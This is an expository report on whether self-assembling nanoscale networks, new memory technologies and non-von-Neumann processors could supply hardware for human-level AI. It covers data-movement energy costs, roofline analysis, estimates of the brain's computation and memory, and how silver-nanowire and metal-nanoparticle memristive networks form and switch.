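# Self-assembling networks, new memory and non-von-Neumann processors as hardware for human-level AI

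## What AI hardware does and where it spends time and energy

Neural networks, the programs behind almost all current AI, run on chips that do arithmetic very quickly and fetch their numbers from separate memory, a layout computers have had since the 1940s. Researchers are pursuing several alternatives: webs of nanoscale wires or particles that assemble themselves, new memory technologies, and processors that do arithmetic where the data are stored. Combined progress on these might or might not make hardware feasible for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people can do. Judging this requires knowing how present hardware uses its time and electricity, because each alternative would save a different part of them.

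### Matrix-vector multiplication

A neural network consists mostly of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights from data, and inference puts the finished network to use. In both, the main calculation is the multiplication of a matrix (a grid of weights) by a vector (a list of inputs). With six weights and two inputs it looks like this:

```
[ 2  -1 ]   [ 4 ]   [ 2×4 + (-1)×5 ]   [  3 ]
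[ 0   3 ] × [ 5 ] = [ 0×4 +   3×5  ] = [ 15 ]
[ 1   1 ]           [ 1×4 +   1×5  ]   [  9 ]
```

To compute each output, the hardware multiplies each input by its weight in one row of the matrix and adds the results. A simple non-linear step, such as setting negative outputs to zero, then produces the input to the next matrix. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so six weights require 12 operations. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second.

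Today's language models have billions of weights, compared with six in the example. Most are transformers, which process text in tokens (short words or pieces of words), and *Reduced Matrix Multiplication* (2026) describes transformer inference as mainly matrix multiplication. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) reports that multiplications by weight matrices account for over 90% of the training FLOP at 30 billion weights. The computation can therefore be estimated from the number of weights. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, a rule that *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) calls standard accounting. Training takes about three times as much, or 6 FLOP, because after each forward pass the computer works backwards through the network to find how every weight contributed to the error, which requires two more matrix multiplications per layer.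 In models that activate only some of their weights for each token, only the active weights count.

An operation's share of the arithmetic is a poor guide to its share of the runtime. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, measured one layer of BERT, an early transformer, during training on NVIDIA's V100 chips. Matrix multiplications made up 99.80% of the FLOP but only 61% of the runtime. Normalisation and similar small steps, which do almost no arithmetic but read and write whole arrays of numbers, took the other 39%. The team made the layer run 1.30 times as fast by merging such steps, so that intermediate results no longer went out to memory and back, and by improving the data layout. The chips and software are old now, but these small steps still do little arithmetic for the amount of data they move.

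### The von Neumann bottleneck

That cause is the von Neumann architecture, the standard computer design, in which memory and processor are separate and data travel between them. A weight must be moved from memory to the processor before it can be used. Chip designers reduce the problem with several levels of memory. A small amount of SRAM, a fast but bulky type, sits beside the arithmetic units, and a larger cache serves the whole chip. Most of the data sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of ordinary working memory (DRAM) next to the processor. Each level further from the arithmetic units holds more data and takes more time and energy to reach.

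*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) models the energy use of AI chips from published measurements of their parts. The figures below are for NVIDIA's A100, a chip from 2020. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

| Step on an A100 | Energy |
|---|---|
| One FLOP in the matrix unit, 16-bit numbers | 0.70 pJ |
| One byte from SRAM beside the arithmetic units | 12.7 pJ |
| One byte from the chip-wide cache | 37.7 pJ |
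| One byte from HBM | 104.9 pJ |

Fetching a 16-bit (two-byte) weight from HBM takes about 210 pJ, and using it for one multiplication and one addition takes 1.4 pJ. The fetch therefore takes 150 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Fetching the weight from the nearest SRAM still takes about 18 times as much.

*Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) reports similarly large gaps between the energy used for arithmetic and for moving data in two older generations of chips. In the first, an operation used at most 3.7 pJ, while a 64-bit transfer from outside the chip used 1,300 to 2,600 pJ. In a later one, a 32-bit operation used 1.31 pJ and a 64-bit transfer from HBM used 250 to 450 pJ. The exact ratios mean little because the transfers and operations differ in size, but they are in the hundreds for both generations. Some of the energy that appears to go to arithmetic is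 also spent moving data. According to *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the arithmetic unit itself uses only a tiny fraction of a chip's energy, and most of the rest goes to moving data through caches, registers and wiring.

Time and energy follow different rules, and hardware can improve one without the other. The slowest part of the machine sets the time, since faster parts work in its shadow. Energy is a sum over everything that happens. Karfakis and colleagues write it as

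E = Σ Nᵢeᵢ + P × T

where Nᵢ is the number of operations or bytes of each kind, eᵢ the energy of one of them, P the power that the chip draws when idle, and T the running time. They found runs on the A100 whose times matched within 10% and whose energy per chip differed by up to 6.6 times.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Whether a calculation suffers from the bottleneck depends on how often it uses each byte after fetching it. The measure is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved. When a matrix with m rows and k columns multiplies n vectors at once, the work is 2mkn FLOP, and the numbers to move are the matrix, the inputs and the outputs: mk + kn + mn of them. With b bytes per number,

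intensity = 2mkn / (b × (mk + kn + mn))

The intensity is about 2/b for a large matrix and a single vector, which is 2 FLOP per byte for one-byte numbers, however large the matrix is. With n vectors, the chip uses each weight n times per fetch, so the intensity rises to nearly 2n/b as long as n is much smaller than the matrix's dimensions.

The roofline formula turns intensity into speed:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × intensity)

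Bandwidth is the number of bytes that can move between memory and processor per second. On a graph of the formula, speed rises with intensity until the arithmetic units reach their limit, then stays flat. Engineers call a calculation on the rising part memory-bound and one on the flat part compute-bound.

Language models do both kinds of work. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, divide inference into prefill, in which the model processes the whole input at once, and decode, in which it produces its answer one token at a time. Prefill resembles training: many tokens share each fetched weight, and it is often compute-bound. Decode is memory-bound, because every new token depends on the last and needs the weights all over again. Hardware development has widened the gap. The two Google engineers give an 80-fold rise in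 the 64-bit FLOP/s of NVIDIA's processors from 2012 to 2022, against a 17-fold rise in bandwidth. (AI uses shorter number formats than 64 bits.)

### The reference accelerator

An accelerator is a processor built for this kind of arithmetic. Later comparisons use the Rubin GPU, NVIDIA's newest data-centre chip that ships in volume, as their example. NVIDIA sells it in racks of 72 under the name Vera Rubin NVL72. Sales of the Vera Rubin platform were nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

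NVIDIA lists 288 GB of HBM per Rubin chip and a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. The bandwidth is down from the 22 terabytes per second that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* still gave in August 2026. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* attributes the reduction to limits at the memory suppliers.

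The peak speed depends on the number format. NVIDIA's headline figure of 50 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP) assumes sparsity, which means the chip skips certain weights that are zero. The table below uses the dense figures, which don't assume sparsity. Its last two columns follow from the roofline formula.

| Number format | Peak, dense | Intensity needed to reach the peak | Share of peak with one token at a time |
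|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 35 petaFLOP/s | 1,823 FLOP per byte | 0.2% |
| 8-bit | 17.5 petaFLOP/s | 911 FLOP per byte | 0.2% |
| 16-bit | 4 petaFLOP/s | 208 FLOP per byte | 0.5% |

The rest of this report uses the 8-bit figure, 17.5 petaFLOP/s, because each weight then takes one byte and the rate applies to both training and inference.

The chip's power draw is less certain, because NVIDIA's table doesn't list it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* relayed an unofficial figure of 2.3 kilowatts, up from an earlier 1.8. NVIDIA states that a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 of the chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. If the 100 megawatts covers the whole site, chips drawing 2.3 kilowatts would leave very little for the other processors, the network and the cooling, so they probably run below their maximum power. Chips are often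 more efficient that way. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of small accelerators for use outside data centres, found the lowest energy per FLOP at a medium clock speed. At 2.3 kilowatts, the reference accelerator's peak is about 7.6 × 10¹² 8-bit FLOP/s per watt, or 0.13 pJ per FLOP.

A hypothetical model with 100 billion 8-bit weights, all of them active, illustrates the roofline. (The size is a round number, not an estimate of what human-level AI would need.) The weights fill 100 GB and fit on one chip. Reading them once takes 5.2 milliseconds, which limits output for a single user to 192 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.011 milliseconds at peak speed, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

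The usual remedy is batching, in which the chip serves many users together and applies each fetched weight to all of their tokens. With a matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, processing about 500 tokens at once would bring the reference accelerator to its peak. Batching also saves energy. On the A100 figures, when 150 tokens share the fetch of a weight from HBM, the fetch energy per token falls to the energy of the arithmetic. The bottleneck therefore matters most for a single copy of a model that has to run fast, and much less for a thousand copies that share their weights.

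Batching has limits because each conversation has its own KV cache, a store of intermediate results that the chip must read again for every new token and that conversations cannot share as they share weights. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) fits an energy formula to measurements of 13 models on NVIDIA's H100 and applies it to AI agents, whose prompts have a median length of 68,000 tokens, compared with about a thousand for ordinary prompts. By this formula, an agent's request takes 13 times the energy of an ordinary one. If the chip keeps and reuses the results for repeated parts of the prompt, the factor falls to 4.8, and the KV cache accounts for 86% of what remains.

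Decode also wastes energy on unnecessary arithmetic. A GPU's matrix units work on blocks of fixed size, and when there are too few tokens to fill a block, the chip pads it with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues counted up to 64 times as many operations as the task required on an A100 with small batches, and this padding took up to a fifth of the energy above idle. Even for memory-bound work, more bandwidth doesn't always save the most energy. In their simulated cluster of 144 such chips, doubling the FLOP/s saved more energy in decode (31%) than doubling the bandwidth (26%), because faster arithmetic left time for larger batches. When the batches and the division of work stayed the same, neither change saved more than 6%.

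### Three questions of feasibility

"Feasible" can mean three things, and a piece of hardware may pass on one and fail on another.

To run a human-level system at human speed, hardware needs enough memory to hold the weights, enough bandwidth to read them in time, and enough FLOP/s. Estimates of what the brain does are one guide to how much of each is needed, but they span many orders of magnitude.

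Training the model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at 6 FLOP per weight per token. The chip that could run the model at 192 tokens per second would need almost 11 years to train it, even at peak speed, which real training does not reach. Ivanov and colleagues cite an optimised system of their time that reached 30% of peak speed. Training hardware must also use the same weights in the reverse direction for the backward pass, hold many intermediate results, and rewrite the weights repeatedly. A memory that wears out after a limited number of writes may therefore work well for inference, where the weights stay fixed, but be useless for training.

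At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, the same training run would use about 240 megawatt-hours at peak speed and about 800 at 30% of peak. The total cost includes chips as well as electricity, so a device that saves energy but stores few weights for its price can still cost more overall.

### Three lines of research

Self-assembled networks are random webs of nanowires or nanoparticles whose contacts change resistance in response to past voltages and currents. Researchers hope that one cheap material can store and process signals in the same place. New memory technologies, from taller stacks to devices that keep their contents without power, are meant to hold more weights closer to the arithmetic circuits and deliver them faster, with less energy per byte. Non-von-Neumann processors multiply inside the memory array, work only when a pulse arrives, or change the route that data take. Their designers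 hope to avoid most data movement.

Even a memory chip that used no energy would save only about a third of what the A100 spends fetching data from HBM. Of the 13.1 pJ spent on each bit, Karfakis and colleagues attribute 4.6 to the memory and its link and 8.5 to overhead on the processor chip. A rough calculation for the reference accelerator also suggests a limited saving. Ma and Patterson put a current HBM stack at 40 watts for 1,638 gigabytes per second, or 24 pJ per byte. At Rubin's full bandwidth, that makes about 470 of the reported 2,300 watts. To save much of the remainder, designers have to shorten the path data takes on the processor or do the arithmetic somewhere else.

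## How much computation and memory the human brain implies

The human brain does everything that human-level AI would have to do, so researchers use it to estimate how much computing power such a system needs. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, considered four estimation methods and consulted more than 30 experts. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at any cognitive task, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He warns that the experts who talked to him may have leaned towards lower numbers.

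### What a brain-based estimate can show

Carlsmith compares the problem to checking whether you have enough bricks for a bridge by counting the bricks in an existing one. That number would be enough, but a better design might need fewer. Similarly, the brain gives an estimate of the computing resources that would be enough in principle, but the minimum could be much lower.

Having enough computing power doesn't mean that anyone knows how to reproduce what a brain does. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A shortage of computing power is unlikely to be the reason, because even at a million FLOP/s per neuron, the top of his range, simulating the worm's neurons would take only 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s.

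The estimates also leave out memory. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep all the arithmetic units busy, so a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may not meet a budget of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the arithmetic needed to reproduce the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, which send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike crosses to the next neuron at a synapse, and the strength of the synapse determines how much the spike raises or lowers that neuron's voltage. A neuron whose voltage reaches a threshold sends a spike of its own. The basic calculation is

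FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Average spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The firing rate is lower than many earlier authors assumed. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average. But Carlsmith cites a 2003 study in which Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie estimated an average of 0.16 for the cortex, the brain's outer layer. If the true average is instead 10, the top of the range rises to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

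The low figure of one FLOP per spike treats a synapse as a single stored weight. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the computer only has to add the weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. The high figure of 100 allows for more complicated synapses. One author he cites budgets 40 FLOP to model how a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

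A model of the brain must also calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total. The upper figure is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a standard set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. He allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which changes the synapses over time, so the upper figure for learning is also 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls learning one of the largest uncertainties. He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, because most of them are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

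The three ranges agree closely because Carlsmith didn't derive them independently. He started from one FLOP per spike and asked what a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover. The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is a judgement about which simple models are good enough, and nobody has tested it by building a working brain model.

### Estimates from vision, heat and communication

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales the computation required up to the whole brain. The retina is the usual choice because its job is fairly well understood. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that it detects edges and motion. He multiplied a million output cells by 100 calculations per detection and 10 detections per second, which gives 10⁹ calculations per second. Recent neural networks that predict the spikes of those cells need far more, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴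 FLOP/s for the whole retina. The brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain, and the neural networks' figures imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's shorter account, also describes a version of the functional method based on the visual cortex. An image-recognition network needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at a human pace of ten images per second. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so simply scaling up by neuron count gives 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is surely too low, because the visual cortex does much more than classify images, and such networks fail on some images that people find easy. Carlsmith gives the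 functional method less weight for reasons like these.

The limit method derives an upper bound on the brain's computation from its energy use. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. (Anders Sandberg's published figure, which Carlsmith quotes, is 1.6 × 10²² because he used a smaller energy per bit.) One FLOP consists of many simpler logic operations, so the limit in FLOP/s should be lower. Carlsmith thinks the computation required is unlikely to exceed this bound but doesn't consider the argument airtight, because a physical process that uses very little energy can take an enormous amount of arithmetic to simulate.

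The last method estimates the brain's computation from its internal communication. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* measures communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which a machine follows links through a large network of data. It estimates that the brain performs 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight supercomputers had a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

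This result isn't fully independent of the estimates based on counting spikes. AI Impacts' ranges for the brain, as Carlsmith reports them, are 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which multiply to exactly its TEPS range. The communication method is therefore another count of spikes, at about 530 FLOP per spike instead of 1 to 100. The 530 comes from the design of supercomputers, and AI Impacts hasn't investigated whether the brain's ratio is similar.

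### Why the estimates differ so much

The largest differences between estimates come from the level of detail at which the brain is simulated. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated what it would take to emulate a human brain, or copy its workings in software.

| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ |
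| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² |
| Concentrations of the chemicals in the cells | 10²⁵ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level to lie between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. They were interested in copying brains, whereas Carlsmith estimates only what is needed to match the brain's performance on tasks, which may require much less detail. The two sets of numbers are therefore only partly comparable.

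Carlsmith counts arithmetic at a synapse only when a spike arrives, but many simulations update every synapse at fixed intervals, typically a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. At one FLOP per update, updating 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Neurons may do more than the simple models allow. Carlsmith cites a 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained a seven-layer neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex. The network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so 10¹¹ such neurons would need about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But the study shows only that this much computation is enough to imitate the neuron model, and less might also be enough. The accuracy of the neuron model is also uncertain.

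Counting small parts can greatly overstate how much a machine computes. Carlsmith applies his method to NVIDIA's V100 chip as if nobody knew how it worked. The chip has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second, so one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times less. Carlsmith finds this and similar arguments for lower numbers more convincing than the arguments for higher ones. However, the comparison is weakened by the fact that engineers design chips so that the fine details of a transistor don't matter, while evolution had no reason to do the same with neurons.

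### Is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s enough?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound on the computation that artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires. His standard for AGI is stricter than this report's standard for human-level AI, because the system must do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also assumes that people have known how to build it for about three years and have had time to make it efficient.

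Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes and lowers it. He thinks the estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses comes from repeated rounding up and from assuming that all neurons have as many synapses as the large ones in the cortex. With 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving at most one spike per second, there are at most 10¹⁴ spikes to process per second. He allows one FLOP for each spike because he finds plausible a model of the cortex in which groups of synapses do little more than logical ANDs and ORs.

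He then expects a further reduction in computation of perhaps 100 times, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods could run them directly without simulating neurons. He admits that he doesn't justify this figure. He compares simulating neurons to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to reproduce it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, but good-enough imitations had already run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

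On this basis, Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single 2023 gaming PC could run such an AGI at human speed. He has in mind a PC with NVIDIA's RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

A commenter on the post accepts the figure of 10¹⁴ spikes per second but denies that a graphics card could process them with only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Brain activity is sparse because most possible connections don't exist and most neurons are silent at any moment. The card reaches its peak speed only on dense matrices, where it multiplies every entry, including the zeros. The commenter estimates that a dense version would need 10¹⁵ entries, at least nine-tenths of them zeros, and 100 updates per second. That makes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's bound.

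The commenter's second objection is the von Neumann bottleneck. A card running a single brain model would have to fetch about one byte from memory for every FLOP. Fetching 10¹⁴ bytes per second would take about 100 cards. A processor that stored its weights next to its arithmetic units and computed only when a spike arrived would avoid both problems.

In his replies, Byrnes disputes the premise that an AI has to copy the brain's sparse network, but he doesn't directly address the figure of 10¹⁷. He uses GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to argue that the brain's design doesn't save arithmetic. He supposes that a tenth of the cortex does roughly GPT-3's job and that one thought takes 0.3 seconds. If the whole cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that tenth uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought. He estimates that a forward and a backward pass through GPT-3 together take 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth as much.

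That figure is too low. At 6 FLOP per weight, the two passes through GPT-3's 175 billion weights take about 10¹² FLOP, which reduces the advantage from ten times to three. The commenter assumes 10¹³ FLOP/s for the brain and finds no clear difference. These inputs are too rough to show that either design uses less arithmetic, but the comparison does support Byrnes's narrower point that a dense program can do some of the brain's work without imitating its wiring. We don't yet know whether that is true of all cognitive work, and the objection applies in full to any software that needs brain-like sparsity.

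### Memory

If each synapse needs one byte, storing the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses takes 100 to 1,000 terabytes. Carlsmith lists estimates of the information in one synapse that range from 0.25 bits to at least 4.7 bits. Multiplying these by the number of synapses gives about 3 to 600 terabytes.

Storing which neurons are connected can take more memory than storing the strengths of the connections. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes 37 bits, so a list with one such address for each of 10¹⁴ synapses fills about 460 terabytes. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of the human brain, storing the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

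Byrnes argues that the brain has learned much less than these figures suggest. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model, such as vocabulary and facts. GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and he thinks it holds 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. That would put about 1 gigabyte in that tenth of the cortex, and about 10 in the whole cortex. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with 10 gigabytes. Ten gigabytes is about 10¹¹ bits, which spread over 10¹⁴ synapses is a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

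Byrnes suggests that the brain uses so many synapses for so little information because each synapse calculates as well as stores. If a thousand calculations use the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it, while a computer can store the fact once and fetch it each time.

Byrnes revised the figure in June 2024, after a reader pointed to Kim Peek, a man who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text of those books alone takes up at least 3 gigabytes, and he now prefers an upper limit of 100 gigabytes. He says the change hardly affects his conclusions, but it matters more than that for his gaming PC, because 100 gigabytes don't fit in the graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory. A larger accelerator would still hold them easily.

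Another commenter raised a more serious objection, that the estimate assumes without showing that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language ability requires. Byrnes has also conceded that he confused the information a brain has learned with the capacity it needs to learn. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, almost all of them wrong, in case one turns out to be right. A finished system could drop them and fit into much less memory. Byrnes expects AGI to go on learning while it runs, but thinks that keeping track of these explanations would matter less than 1% of the time. He still lists among his main doubts the possibility that AGI needs 10 to 100 terabytes.

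### Energy and a lifetime of computation

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by an estimate of its FLOP/s gives the energy it uses per FLOP. Multiplying the same estimate by 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, gives the brain's total computation by that age.

| Assumed FLOP/s | Energy per FLOP | FLOP in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 pJ | 10²² |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.2 pJ | 10²³ |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.02 pJ | 10²⁴ |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.0002 pJ | 10²⁶ |

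The reference accelerator's 0.13 pJ per 8-bit FLOP at peak falls within this range, so whether the brain is more efficient than the chip depends on which estimate is correct. The energy per spike arriving at a synapse is more certain, because it doesn't depend on how many FLOP a spike is worth. At 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ such spikes per second, the brain's 20 watts works out to between 2 and 0.02 pJ per spike. Signaling uses less than this, because some of the 20 watts keeps the cells alive. Even so, 0.02 pJ is about 7 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit.

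Byrnes doubts that energy matters much for running a human-level system. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power as the brain would draw 20 kilowatts, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost $2 an hour. That is less than a worker's wage in rich countries, though it leaves out the price of the hardware.

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for 30 years is a rough guide to training, since a person learns almost everything they know within that time. Relative to the computation needed to run them, people use far less computation to learn than today's AI does. Byrnes notes that raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work, and he cites an estimate of several hundred million for the same ratio in AI. He has no good explanation for the gap. Some people argue that a brain of this size would ideally learn for millions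 of years, and that humans stop early because they die. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference.

The lifetime figure also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's structure and its way of learning. If this inherited design is large and intricate, engineers may need far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to find something equivalent. Byrnes thinks a small team of programmers could work it out by trial and error. If he is right, the lifetime figure is a fair guide to training, but only for an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person.

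## How self-assembled nanoscale networks form and change

A synapse stores the strength of a connection in the same place where it acts on a signal, and no two brains have the same wiring. Self-assembled networks share both features. Researchers scatter nanowires or nanoparticles over a surface at random, without drawing the circuit or setting each contact individually. They call the contacts memristive junctions because their resistance depends on past signals.

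### From atomic switches to networks

Around 2012, Adam Stieg, James Gimzewski and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Japan's National Institute for Materials Science built the first of these networks from atomic switches, memory devices in which a thread of silver atoms grows and shrinks inside silver sulphide. The review *Neuromorphic nanowire networks* (2021) describes how they used lithography, the optical printing of chip patterns, to place copper posts 100 nanometres high and a micrometre apart, and then grew silver wires from the posts. Sulphur gas turned the surface of the wires into silver sulphide, so that each crossing became an atomic switch. Groups in Dublin, Tsukuba, Sydney and Turin later used ready-made silver wires with a polymer coating, which they could drip or spray onto a surface.

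Nanoparticle networks have a separate history. *Brain-inspired computing with self-assembled networks of nano-objects* (Vahl, Milano and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers saw films of bismuth particles switch more than five years before Hewlett-Packard announced its memristor in 2008, but didn't appreciate what they had seen. Researchers needed about another decade to produce the effect reliably in large numbers of devices.

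### Silver nanowires

*Self-organizing neuromorphic nanowire networks as stochastic dynamical systems* (Milano, Michieletti and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical way to make a nanowire network. The wires are 20 to 50 micrometres long and about 115 nanometres thick, and are coated with PVP, an insulating polymer. The team puts a 20-microlitre drop of alcohol containing the wires on a square centimetre of silicon oxide. The alcohol evaporates and leaves a tangle of wires, and the team then adds gold electrodes. The process requires neither lithography nor a clean room.

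The 2021 review gives typical densities of 10 junctions and 0.5 wires per square micrometre. At a billion junctions per square centimetre, a single layer with as many junctions as the brain has synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) would cover 10 to 100 square metres. Networks of long wires can be much sparser. The amount of silver in the drop suggests that the recipe above yields about half a million wires per square centimetre, a hundredth of the review's wire density.

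A junction switches on when a silver filament bridges the gap between two crossing wires. When the wires are at different voltages, silver atoms in the more positive wire lose an electron each and become ions (Ag → Ag⁺ + e⁻). The electric field pulls the ions through the coating to the other wire, where they regain an electron and turn back into metal (Ag⁺ + e⁻ → Ag). The deposit grows into a filament, and once it crosses the gap, the junction's conductance, the inverse of its resistance, rises steeply. The narrowest part of the filament can be as thin as an atom. Its conductance then comes in multiples of 2e²/h, where e is the electron's charge and h is Planck's constant. One unit corresponds to a resistance of 12,900 ohms.

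When the voltage ends, the filament dissolves. A thin filament has a lot of surface for its volume, and its atoms move in ways that reduce the surface energy. Small voltages that arise inside the junction, as in a battery, speed this up. Caravelli, Milano and colleagues (2025) say in *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems* that the resulting memory lasts milliseconds to seconds. Thicker filaments last longer. Across all kinds of networks, Vahl and colleagues give lifetimes from less than a microsecond to months or years, depending on the voltage and current that formed the filament.

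### Metal nanoparticles

To make a nanoparticle network, researchers aim a beam of metal particles, often tin, at a surface in a vacuum chamber. The first particles form isolated islands. As more arrive, the islands merge, and when they cover about 68% of the surface, a connected path first links the two electrodes. Researchers stop the beam close to this point, called the percolation threshold, which leaves groups of touching particles separated by tiny gaps.

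Electrons can cross such a gap by tunnelling, a quantum effect that weakens exponentially as the gap widens, so a small movement of atoms changes the conductance a lot. Under a weak electric field, surface atoms pile up into a bump, or hillock, which narrows the gap. A stronger or longer-lasting field extends the hillock into a filament that bridges the gap. Hillocks flatten after the voltage ends. Electromigration, the drift of metal atoms in an electric current, breaks the filaments. Caravelli and colleagues give typical timescales of microseconds, which makes these junctions at least a thousand times faster than nanowire junctions.

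The switching mechanism depends on the metal. Caravelli and colleagues find no evidence so far that the chemical steps seen in silver wires play a part in tin particles in a vacuum, but Vahl and colleagues attribute switching in silver particles to those steps. The materials also differ in durability. Early tin networks were fragile, but letting in a little air and moisture during deposition made later ones stable for many months. Networks of silver-gold alloy particles have worked for months in ordinary air.

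### How one switch affects the others

Despite these differences, one form of equation describes both kinds of junction:

dg/dt = F(g, v, t)

Here g is the state of the junction's memory, from 0 (no filament) to 1 (complete filament), v is the voltage across the junction, and t is time. The function F describes how the material responds, and a second function converts g into a conductance.

Kirchhoff's laws, the basic rules of electrical circuits, relate the junctions' voltages and currents to each other. The current flowing into each wire equals the current flowing out, and the voltages along any path between the electrodes add up to the applied voltage. At each step, a simulation uses these laws to calculate every junction's voltage, then uses the equation to update every g.

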